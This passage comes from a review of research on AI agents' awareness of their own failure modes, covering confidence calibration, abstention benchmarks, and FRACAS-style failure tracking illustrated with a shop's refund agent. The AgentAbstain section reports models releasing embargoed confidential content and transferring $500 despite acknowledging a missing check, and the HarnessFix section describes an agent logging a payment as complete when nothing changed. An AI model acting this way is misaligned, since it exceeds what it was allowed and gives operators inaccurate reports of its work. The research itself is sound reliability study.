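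Confidence fell during most GPT and Claude runs, but the decline did little to predict the outcome. Kaddour and colleagues treat Claude as a partial exception because its declines correlated weakly with success, but a useful warning sign would correlate with failure. Claude's confidence fell by an average of 46 points in successful runs and 38 in failed ones, so stopping runs after a large drop would have stopped a slightly larger share of successful runs than of failed ones.

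An earlier study, *Do Large Language Models Know What They Are Capable Of?* (Barkan, Black and Sourbut, 2025), found the opposite trend. It gave ten models 499 tasks from SWE-bench Verified, an older set of software problems, and asked for a new estimate after every tool call. The Claude Sonnet models became more overconfident as they worked. Their discrimination improved at first and then fell below its starting level, because their confidence rose quickly in runs that would succeed and more slowly but steadily in runs that would fail. Only four of the ten models discriminated significantly better at the end than after the first step, and models that reasoned before answering had no advantage.

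Differences in method may explain why confidence rose in one study and fell in the other. Barkan and colleagues asked the agent itself during its work, while Kaddour and colleagues showed the trace to a second copy of the agent and told it to consider signs of confusion. The studies also used different models. A team would need to test its own agent with its own wording before treating a falling confidence estimate as a warning.

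These experiments used models from 2025 or earlier. The Princeton results suggest that newer models' stated confidence is more realistic on average, but that they are not consistently better at identifying their failures.

### Looking for bugs

Asking GPT and Claude to look for bugs improved their calibration. For GPT-5.2-Codex, the request lowered estimates of success by 11 points on successful patches and 12 on failed ones, so the model became more pessimistic overall but barely better at telling the two apart. Rescaling the original estimates with a formula gave much better calibration than the new prompt.

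The other two models lowered their estimates more for failed patches than for successful ones. Gemini's fell by 18 points on failed patches and 5 on successful ones, and Claude's by 16 and 8, but neither model's difference was statistically significant. One failed patch, a one-line change to a library catalogue, shows what a real improvement would look like. An ordinary reviewer gave it an 85% chance of success, while a reviewer looking for faults noticed that another part of the program would still leave out the new field and lowered the estimate to 25%.

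### Rewards for honest confidence

Developers can also train a model to state accurate confidence. Hathidara's method uses the Brier score as a reward, comparing the agent's confidence *c* at each step with the run's final outcome *Y* (1 or 0):

reward = 1 − (*c* − *Y*)²

Suppose a refund run has a 30% chance of success. A model that states 30% receives a reward of 0.51 if the run succeeds and 0.91 if it fails, or 0.79 on average. A model that states 90% receives 0.99 if the run succeeds and 0.19 if it fails, or 0.43 on average. Stating the true probability gives the highest average reward, so the rule penalises confident errors without rewarding a model for understating its confidence. Hathidara applied this kind of reward to the result of a whole run, whereas earlier researchers had used it for single answers.

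Hathidara trained Qwen2.5-7B with four versions of the reward in ALFWorld, a text-based simulation of household tasks. The average gap between confidence and success fell from 0.42 to between 0.05 and 0.12. Hathidara points out that much of this improvement came from the agent learning how rare success was. Its average confidence fell from 48% to between 8% and 16%. Only about 6% of all steps belonged to successful runs, so reporting 6% confidence at every step would have closed the gap almost completely.

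Discrimination over the first three steps also improved, from 0.69 to between 0.74 and 0.79, and the agent solved about as many tasks as before. To find the source of this gain, Hathidara tested separately whether confidence is higher on tasks the agent usually solves than on tasks it usually fails, and whether it is higher in successful attempts than in failed attempts at the same task.

Scores improved only in the first comparison. The second started at 0.61 and ended between 0.59 and 0.66, with no reliable gain. In the shop, such an agent might learn that orders with several items are risky, which the manager could also write into a rule, but it would not learn to notice that it had just misread this customer's order.

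On recorded runs, training raised the discrimination of the model's confidence scores to between 0.68 and 0.85 in three environments. However, a simple predictor that used only the position in the run and the length of the output scored between 0.79 and 0.86, and matched or beat the trained confidence scores in two of the three. Long runs tend to fail, so a confidence score taken late in a run can seem to predict failure when it mostly reflects how much time has passed.

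Hathidara then repeated the training in TextWorld, a collection of text games. This time, the agent also became better at telling apart attempts at the same task, by 0.27 at the first step and 0.07 over the first three steps, but not over the whole run. The agent was trained afresh on TextWorld, so the result shows that the method works in a second environment, but not that what an agent learns in one environment helps it in another.

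### A record of past failures

An easier approach is to leave the model unchanged and show it how often it has failed. Barkan and colleagues offered models nine programming contracts, one at a time, which a model could accept or decline. For each contract it accepted, the model gained a dollar if it succeeded and lost a dollar if it failed. Its earlier decisions and results stayed in the conversation. The researchers chose the contracts so that the model could solve half of them.

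Claude Sonnet 3.5 learned to accept fewer contracts. By the fifth contract it was accepting about half, and its profits rose, although its discrimination had not improved. GPT-4.1 hardly changed its behaviour and earned roughly nothing. Even after repeated failures, every model's average predicted chance of success remained above 50%.

Profits can rise even if a model gets no better at distinguishing solvable contracts from unsolvable ones, because it had not been using its confidence to decide which contracts to accept. Suppose 50 of 100 contracts are solvable, and each success earns a dollar while each failure loses one. A model that accepts them all earns nothing. If the half in which it has more confidence contains 32 solvable contracts and 18 unsolvable ones, it would earn 14 dollars by declining the other half. Its ranking of the contracts stays the same, and only the cut-off moves.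 A shop could set that cut-off itself instead of relying on the model to learn from its losses.

In *MIRROR*, Wang (2026) gave 16 models a summary of their performance instead of direct experience. The models first answered thousands of questions in eight subjects, which identified each model's weak subjects. They then worked on tasks that combined two subjects. Without help, they attempted and got wrong 60.0% of the parts in their weak subjects. Showing them their own scores left the rate effectively unchanged at 60.5%, but telling them to use the scores lowered it to 51.4%. This measure can't show whether the models got better at recognizing which parts they would get wrong, because a model could also reduce its confident failures by attempting less of everything.

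### Training agents to stop

An agent should sometimes decline a task, either because it is likely to do it badly or because nobody could do it properly, for example when a shop has no record of the order. The contract experiment tested the first case, but most recent tests of agents concern the second.

For single questions, *Fine-Tuning Language Models to Know What They Know* (2026) trains a model so that its reply to "Do you know the answer?" matches what it does when asked the question directly. In one example, the original model correctly named lignite as a brown, fibrous type of coal, but replied that it did not know when asked beforehand whether it knew the answer. The trained model gave the correct answer both times. This consistency is useful, but a model can also be consistently wrong about what it knows.

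Chen, Hayashi and colleagues (2026), in *Agentic Self-Awareness*, tried to get a GPT-5.5 agent to stop when it should by changing the software around the model instead of the model itself. They made blocked versions of tasks the agent could complete, such as a request to recover eleven records when only five had ever existed. An automatic search then tried different prompts, control rules and stopping rules, and kept the set-up that most often led the agent to stop for the right reason.

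On the tasks used for the search, the share of correct refusals rose from 45% to 94% for command-line tasks and from 42% to 61% in a simulated shop. On new shop tasks, the agent correctly refused 8 of 32 blocked tasks, no more than before the search, and completed only 9 of 32 feasible ones, down from 19. A second search, which also gave credit for completing feasible tasks, kept completions at 19, but correct refusals rose only to 10, an increase that could easily be chance. Chen and colleagues didn't measure refusals on new command-line tasks, so the 94% reflects how well the search fitted its own examples.

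### Naming a failure and stopping it

A model can explain a failure mode and still fail in that way. In *AI Knows What's Wrong But Cannot Fix It* (2026), models described their own errors precisely after a correction, proposed a better approach, and then repeated the error in another form. The pattern was stronger when the researchers presented the decision as urgent and irreversible. The scenarios were qualitative, so they show that the behaviour occurs but not how often.

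Chen and colleagues found that, before any search, the agent identified the obstacle in 54 of 64 blocked command-line tasks but correctly stopped in only 26. Part of the gap comes from the strict scoring, which also required the agent to give the right reason and not invent a result, but the agent clearly did not always respond correctly when it recognised an obstacle. The searches widened the gap in one respect. When asked separately, the agent became much better at saying which new shop tasks were feasible, with discrimination rising from 0.63 to at least 0.83, but its refusals hardly improved.

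*AgentAbstain* (Liu, Zhang et al., 2026) tested whether 17 models can tell when to decline a task, using 263 pairs of tasks. The tasks in each pair differ in a single detail, and the agent should complete one and decline the other. A pair counts as a success only if the agent handles both tasks correctly, so an agent that always refuses scores zero. Gemini 3.1 Pro did best, succeeding on 59.5% of the pairs, followed by Claude Opus 4.7 with 59.4%. On average, the models completed 81% of the tasks they should have completed and declined 59% of those they should have declined.

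Some obstacles appeared only during the run. In 74% of the cases where an agent failed to stop for one of these, a tool had already returned the relevant information. The agent may not have understood it, so this figure alone doesn't prove that agents ignore what they know. Some individual runs provide clearer evidence. GPT-5.4 read out a label saying that a document was confidential and under embargo, then produced the protected content. GPT-5.1 and GPT-5.2 acknowledged that a required check was missing and still transferred $500. The models were no more likely to hold back when an action would change something than when the task was only to write a report.

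Experiments on internal activations support the same conclusion. Okcu, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *The belief-action gap in language model agents*, found that agents moving through simple grid worlds often represented relevant information more reliably than they acted on it. In *Interpretability without actionability* (2026), which used patient descriptions written by doctors, a probe of the model's activations separated dangerous cases from harmless ones with a discrimination of 0.98, while the model's written answers identified only 45% of the dangers. The paper reports this as a gap of 53 percentage points, but the two figures measure different things, so subtracting one from the other makes no sense. The results still show that the model's activations contained information that its answers often failed to reflect.

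The gap between knowing and acting can be smaller when a model reasons before answering. *From Knowing to Acting* (2026) asked models whether a task required an outside tool and checked whether they then used one. The standard version of Qwen3-235B judged correctly but acted wrongly more often than the reverse, by 43 percentage points. For the version that reasons before answering, the difference was 2 points. Deciding whether to use a tool is much simpler than deciding whether to abandon a half-finished task, so the improvement may not extend to long runs.

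Asking the agent to reconsider can also help, but it did not help in both settings tested. In the simulated shop, one neutral challenge led the agent to correct 58% of its wrong judgements about feasibility and abandon only 2.5% of its right ones. On the command-line tasks, which tested whether the agent stopped correctly, the challenge fixed none of the failed cases and turned 13% of the cases in which the agent had already stopped into failures. Both results come from tasks used in the search.

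Little evidence so far supports the strong claim that developers can make a model avoid its failure modes by making it aware of them. There is better support for letting software outside the model decide when to intervene, as Sentry does when it supplies guidance only after detecting a failure. In Wang's final condition, a program took away tasks in a model's weak subjects, and confident failures fell from 60.0% to 14.3%. Much of this drop follows from the definition, because a task the model never attempts can't count as its failure.

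The effect on completed work is a fairer measure. If whoever takes over is right about half the time, as in one of Wang's tests, overall success rises from 37% to 48%. But the model would have correctly done 39% of the tasks that were handed over.

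## How well organisations know their systems' failure modes

A model may continue after detecting a problem, so the people who run it need to know where it is likely to fail. Lin and Zhang propose measuring that knowledge with a checklist, an exercise they call awareness mapping. Reliability engineers have long used a different approach, in which an organisation records each failure, finds its cause and confirms that the repair worked.

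### 47 items and five levels

For each layer of the 11-layer failure stack, Lin and Zhang's checklist includes fields of study that deal with that layer's failures. They match memory corruption with error-correcting memory, for example, and changing data with methods for detecting drift. They chose methods because they want awareness to include some familiarity with ways to address a problem. Respondents get one point for each of the 47 fields they know about, and the total corresponds to one of five levels.

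| Level | Score | Expected state of the organisation |
|---|---|---|
| I. Unaware | 0–9 | People notice only obvious failures, such as crashes |
| II. Fragmented awareness | 10–19 | People recognise some failures, mainly in models and applications, and respond piecemeal |
| III. Emerging multi-layer awareness | 20–29 | Teams consider several layers and have some countermeasures, mostly reactive |
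| IV. Proactive systemic awareness | 30–39 | Teams monitor and test several layers, and governance begins to take shape |
| V. Comprehensive cross-layer reliability | 40–47 | The reliability strategy covers all 11 layers, including generative and agentic risks |

If the manager of the online shop knows about alert fatigue, recovery from interface outages and ten other items, she scores 12 and is at Level II.

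### Trials at two conferences

Lin and Zhang tried the checklist during several invited talks and report scores from two 2025 conferences, one on maintenance in Rovinj, Croatia, and one on transport in Lisbon. Participants were mainly engineers, managers and researchers. Most scored below 20, and very few scored above 30. They readily recognised overfitting, noisy data and application outages, but far fewer recognised unstable power, slow execution or drift in systems that keep learning.

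The text doesn't include the number of participants. Both audiences also came from fields that manage physical equipment, so their similar scores are weak evidence about companies that run chatbots or refund agents.

The wording of the question may have lowered the scores. In one passage, respondents mark the fields of study they know about, and in another they mark the issues they are aware of. At the conferences, they marked the issues they had already considered in their work. A maintenance engineer may know that a voltage dip can reset a computer without having considered this for an AI system. She would score the point if asked which issues she was aware of, but not if asked which she had already considered in her work.

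Lin and Zhang conclude that people rarely acknowledge the most consequential risks, including coordination failures between agents. The published list of 47 items can't support this, because no item deals specifically with agents. The exercise also didn't measure how consequential any of the risks were.

### A full score without knowing about agents

Lin and Zhang say in one place that the 47 items include extensions for newer kinds of AI, and in another that all 47 come from conventional AI. Their table supports the second statement because it numbers only the conventional items.

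| Part of the stack | Items that earn a point |
|---|---|
| Hardware, power, system software and AI frameworks | 16 |
| Models and data | 10 |
| Applications, execution, monitoring and learning | 17 |
| AI agent | 0 |
| Topics that span several layers | 4 |

The table also contains more than 70 unnumbered topics for generative and agentic AI, such as hallucination tests, approval mechanisms and checks that an agent is following its plan, but knowing them earns no points. A respondent could score 47 and reach a level that supposedly covers agentic risks without having heard of any of these topics. Lin and Zhang describe the 47 items as a baseline that others can extend. Scoring the missing topics would fix this, but the levels would need new thresholds, because 40 points out of roughly 120 would no longer be comprehensive.

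The shop uses its model through the supplier's interface, so some of the first 16 items don't apply to it, such as testing processors for vibration or planning for a blackout in the supplier's data centre. Yet if its staff knew only the other 31 items, they would reach no higher than Level IV. Some of the 16 do matter to the shop. One concerns conflicts between software libraries, and Shah and colleagues traced more than a fifth of the faults in their sample of agent software to libraries that had changed. It would be fairer to let each organisation remove the items that don't apply and report the share of the rest that it knows.

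The score also measures recognition, although the descriptions of the higher levels are about practice. Nobody asks respondents whether they monitor anything, so a well-read engineer could reach Level IV in a company that tests nothing. It is unclear how an organisation should combine its employees' scores. If five people each know nine items, with no overlap, each is rated "unaware", but together they know 45 items, which is enough for the top level.

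Most importantly, Lin and Zhang don't compare the scores with records of failures. The trials therefore provide no evidence that organisations at Level IV have fewer failures than those at Level II, though this may well be true.

### The case for a simple list

Lin and Zhang acknowledge several of these limits. They call the method deliberately simplified, say that it does not measure depth of knowledge or quality of implementation, and advise treating the score as a rough indication. They argue that asking every team the same questions lets teams compare results and find their blind spots. Participants often told them that unfamiliar items had changed their view of where reliability work should focus.

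That effect is plausible and doesn't depend on the total score. If the manager sees "alert fatigue" on the list and checks whether anyone still reads the shop's alarms, the exercise has been useful even though she scored only 12.

Lin and Zhang also connect the levels to dependability-centred asset management, in which an organisation plans for the reliability, availability, maintainability and safety of its equipment from purchase to disposal. AI systems would be assets, like trains or electrical transformers. An organisation at Level I or II would not be ready to include AI in such plans. At Level III it could start with monitoring and life-cycle planning, and at the top two levels AI reliability would be part of its governance. Including AI in these plans makes sense, but a count of familiar topics is a poor measure of whether an organisation is ready.

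### One wrong refund, from report to repair

The older approach is a failure reporting, analysis and corrective action system (FRACAS), which the United States armed forces introduced in 1985. FRACAS starts with failures that have already happened, whereas FMEA starts with failures that might happen. It is a closed loop because a report stays open until someone verifies that the repair prevents the failure from recurring.

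Pan and colleagues recommend FRACAS for AI systems, with a broader definition of repair that includes retraining the model, revising a policy and tightening a check on the agent's actions. If a system modifies itself and keeps the change, they would also treat that as a repair, with its own version number and a new round of tests.

Suppose the shop's bookkeeper discovers that the agent refunded 120 euros for the 80-euro headphones. She files a report with the trace and the current versions of the model, the prompt and the tools. She then searches the accounts and finds three similar cases. The agent handled 400 refunds on orders with several items that month, so she records a failure rate of 1% (4 of 400) for such refunds.

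An analyst reads the four traces and gives them AgentRx's label "misinterpretation of tool output". The label doesn't show whether the model erred at random or something in the software led to the mistake. *Harnesses That Improve Themselves* (2026) warns that one failed run can contain both kinds of error, and recommends comparing successful and failed attempts at the same task. The analyst therefore replays the four orders ten times each in a test copy of the system, then does the same with the "amount" field renamed "order total". If the agent misreads the figure in 14 of the first 40 runs and in none of the second 40, the field name is very probably a cause.

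The quickest repair would be to add a sentence to the prompt telling the agent not to confuse totals with prices, but *Harnesses That Improve Themselves* notes that such additions pile up until the instructions contradict one another. The shop has better options in *From Failed Trajectories to Reliable LLM Agents* (Chen, Wang and colleagues, 2026), which lists ambiguous tool specifications as a typical flaw in an agent's software and suggests making the specification more precise or validating the values in a call. The shop does both by renaming the field, adding a separate one for the item's price, and blocking any refund above that price.

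*Diagnosis Before Recovery* (2026) makes this choice of repair more systematic. Its method runs an agent on development tasks, identifies the main failure for each family of tasks, and excludes corrections that can't address it. In a simulated household, where the agent often attempted impossible actions, the method allows only corrections for invalid actions. For financial documents, where the agent got the required format wrong, it supplies examples of the format.

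Before testing the repair, the team should write down what would count as success, because it could otherwise easily pick whichever result happened to improve. *Vestrum* (2026), a method for improving the software around an agent, requires every proposal to specify the class of failure the change targets and the checks it should improve. *Trace-to-Architecture* (2026) sets acceptance conditions in advance, both for tasks the change should improve and for tasks that already work and must keep working. The shop might require correct refunds in all 40 replays and in 100 old cases that the agent had handled correctly. *Trace-to-Architecture* also keeps records of rejected changes, which could save a developer from trying the same failed repair again.

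The team needs the second group of tests because a local repair can cause problems elsewhere. *A Survey on AgentOps* (2025) describes such side effects as common in agent systems and recommends repeated validation. In the shop, the bookkeeping program might still depend on a field called "amount" and stop working after the change. The team should also permanently add the four orders to the tests it runs whenever it changes the model, the prompt or a tool.

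Finally, the team updates the monitor and the worksheet. The orchestrator logs each refund that the new check blocks. If the check keeps blocking refunds because the agent mistakes the total for the price, renaming the field hasn't removed the cause, even though no money is being lost.

The team shouldn't close the report too early. If the agent misreads 1% of such refunds, it has a 37% chance of getting through 100 of them without a misreading even if the repair achieved nothing (0.99¹⁰⁰). That chance falls to 5% after about 300 refunds, or roughly three weeks at the shop's volume. The team also has to count misreadings that the new check caught.

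Over a longer period, the shop can plot the total number of failures against the number of refunds and see whether the curve flattens after each repair. Engineers call this reliability growth. If the shop plotted failures against calendar time, a January with few refunds would also flatten the curve, even if the system had not improved.

### Whether the analysis improves the agent

Cemri and colleagues used MAST to redesign two multi-agent systems. ChatDev improved more, from 8 to 13 completed programming tasks out of 32. On HumanEval, a standard set of 164 short programming problems, the same redesign raised ChatDev's score from 89.6% to 91.5%, or about three problems.

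The other system was AG2, in which two agents work together to solve mathematics problems and one of them can run Python code. Cemri and colleagues tried a clearer prompt with a section on verification and, separately, a new team of a problem solver, a coder and a verifier. They tested each version six times on 200 problems.

| Version of AG2 | Accuracy with GPT-4 | Accuracy with GPT-4o |
|---|---|---|
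| Original | 84.75% | 84.25% |
| Clearer prompt with verification | 89.75% | 89.00% |
| Three specialised agents | 85.50% | 88.83% |

The new team helped with GPT-4o, but with GPT-4 the gain was too small to distinguish from chance. The shop would therefore need to retest even a successful repair after changing its model. The clearer prompt helped with both models, though not necessarily because of the verification. Unlike the original, the clearer prompt also told the agent what to return when a problem lacked necessary data. That instruction may explain part of the gain, because the test consists of school problems altered to cause mistakes.

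Counting failure labels gives a different result from counting correct answers. Cemri and colleagues conclude that reorganising the agents worked better than rewriting the prompts in both systems, based on an LLM judge's failure labels for runs before and after the changes. In AG2, however, the rewritten prompt produced more correct answers than the reorganised agents, by a wide margin with GPT-4 and a tiny one with GPT-4o. Developers who judge repairs only by the number of failure labels could therefore choose the wrong one.

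These case studies are only weak evidence for the taxonomy, since no second team tried to improve the same systems without it. An experienced developer might have added a verification step anyway. Cemri and colleagues don't consider the improvements substantial and call for more thorough redesigns.

In their later work with IBM on agents that diagnose IT outages, Cemri and colleagues drew on the failure labels to recommend getting outside confirmation of results and letting ordinary program code decide when a run ends. Both recommendations are reasonable given the failures they found, but the researchers offer no before-and-after test of either.

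The best evidence comes from Chen and colleagues, who automated most of the loop in a system called HarnessFix. They first examined about 57,780 development records from 30 open-source agent projects. A language model classified the records, and people checked the classifications. About 45% of the records concerned the software around the model. Flaws in control flow, tools and logging each appeared in nearly all the projects. The researchers then used the developers' repairs to compile a list of repair types for each part of the software.

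HarnessFix uses four language-model agents. The first converts the trace into numbered steps and links each step to the code, prompt or tool description that shaped it. The second identifies the steps responsible for the failure and combines similar diagnoses into one record. The third selects a repair type and writes a change limited to the affected part. The fourth checks that the change reduces the failure without breaking too much else.

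One of their examples resembles a problem the shop could have. An agent sent a payment request and the log recorded the step as successful, but nothing observable had changed. One type of repair for such cases stops the agent from declaring a task complete until there is evidence of the intended effect.

On four tests covering general questions, software repair, everyday apps and command-line work, HarnessFix improved on the original software by 6.3% to 18.4%. It also outperformed software designed by people and other methods of automatic improvement. When Chen and colleagues removed parts of the system, they found that both the diagnosis and the restricted repairs contributed to the gains. The MAST case studies lack this comparison, which separates the effect of the diagnosis from the effect of making any change.

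HarnessFix repaired agents on benchmarks, where a program can decide whether each run succeeded. An organisation first has to notice its failures and find time to investigate them. Many would also have to build tests before they could check a repair, since three quarters of the teams interviewed for *Measuring Agents in Production* used no formal benchmarks. None of these studies follows companies over time to see whether those that keep failure records end up with more reliable agents.

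If the shop keeps such records, it can use them to measure its awareness more directly than with a score out of 47. For instance, it could track how many wrong refunds its staff find before a customer or an auditor does, and how often a failure returns after the team has closed the report. These figures would still miss failures that nobody has noticed. Lin and Zhang's list, especially with the agent topics included, could prompt the team to look for problems that have never appeared in its reports.
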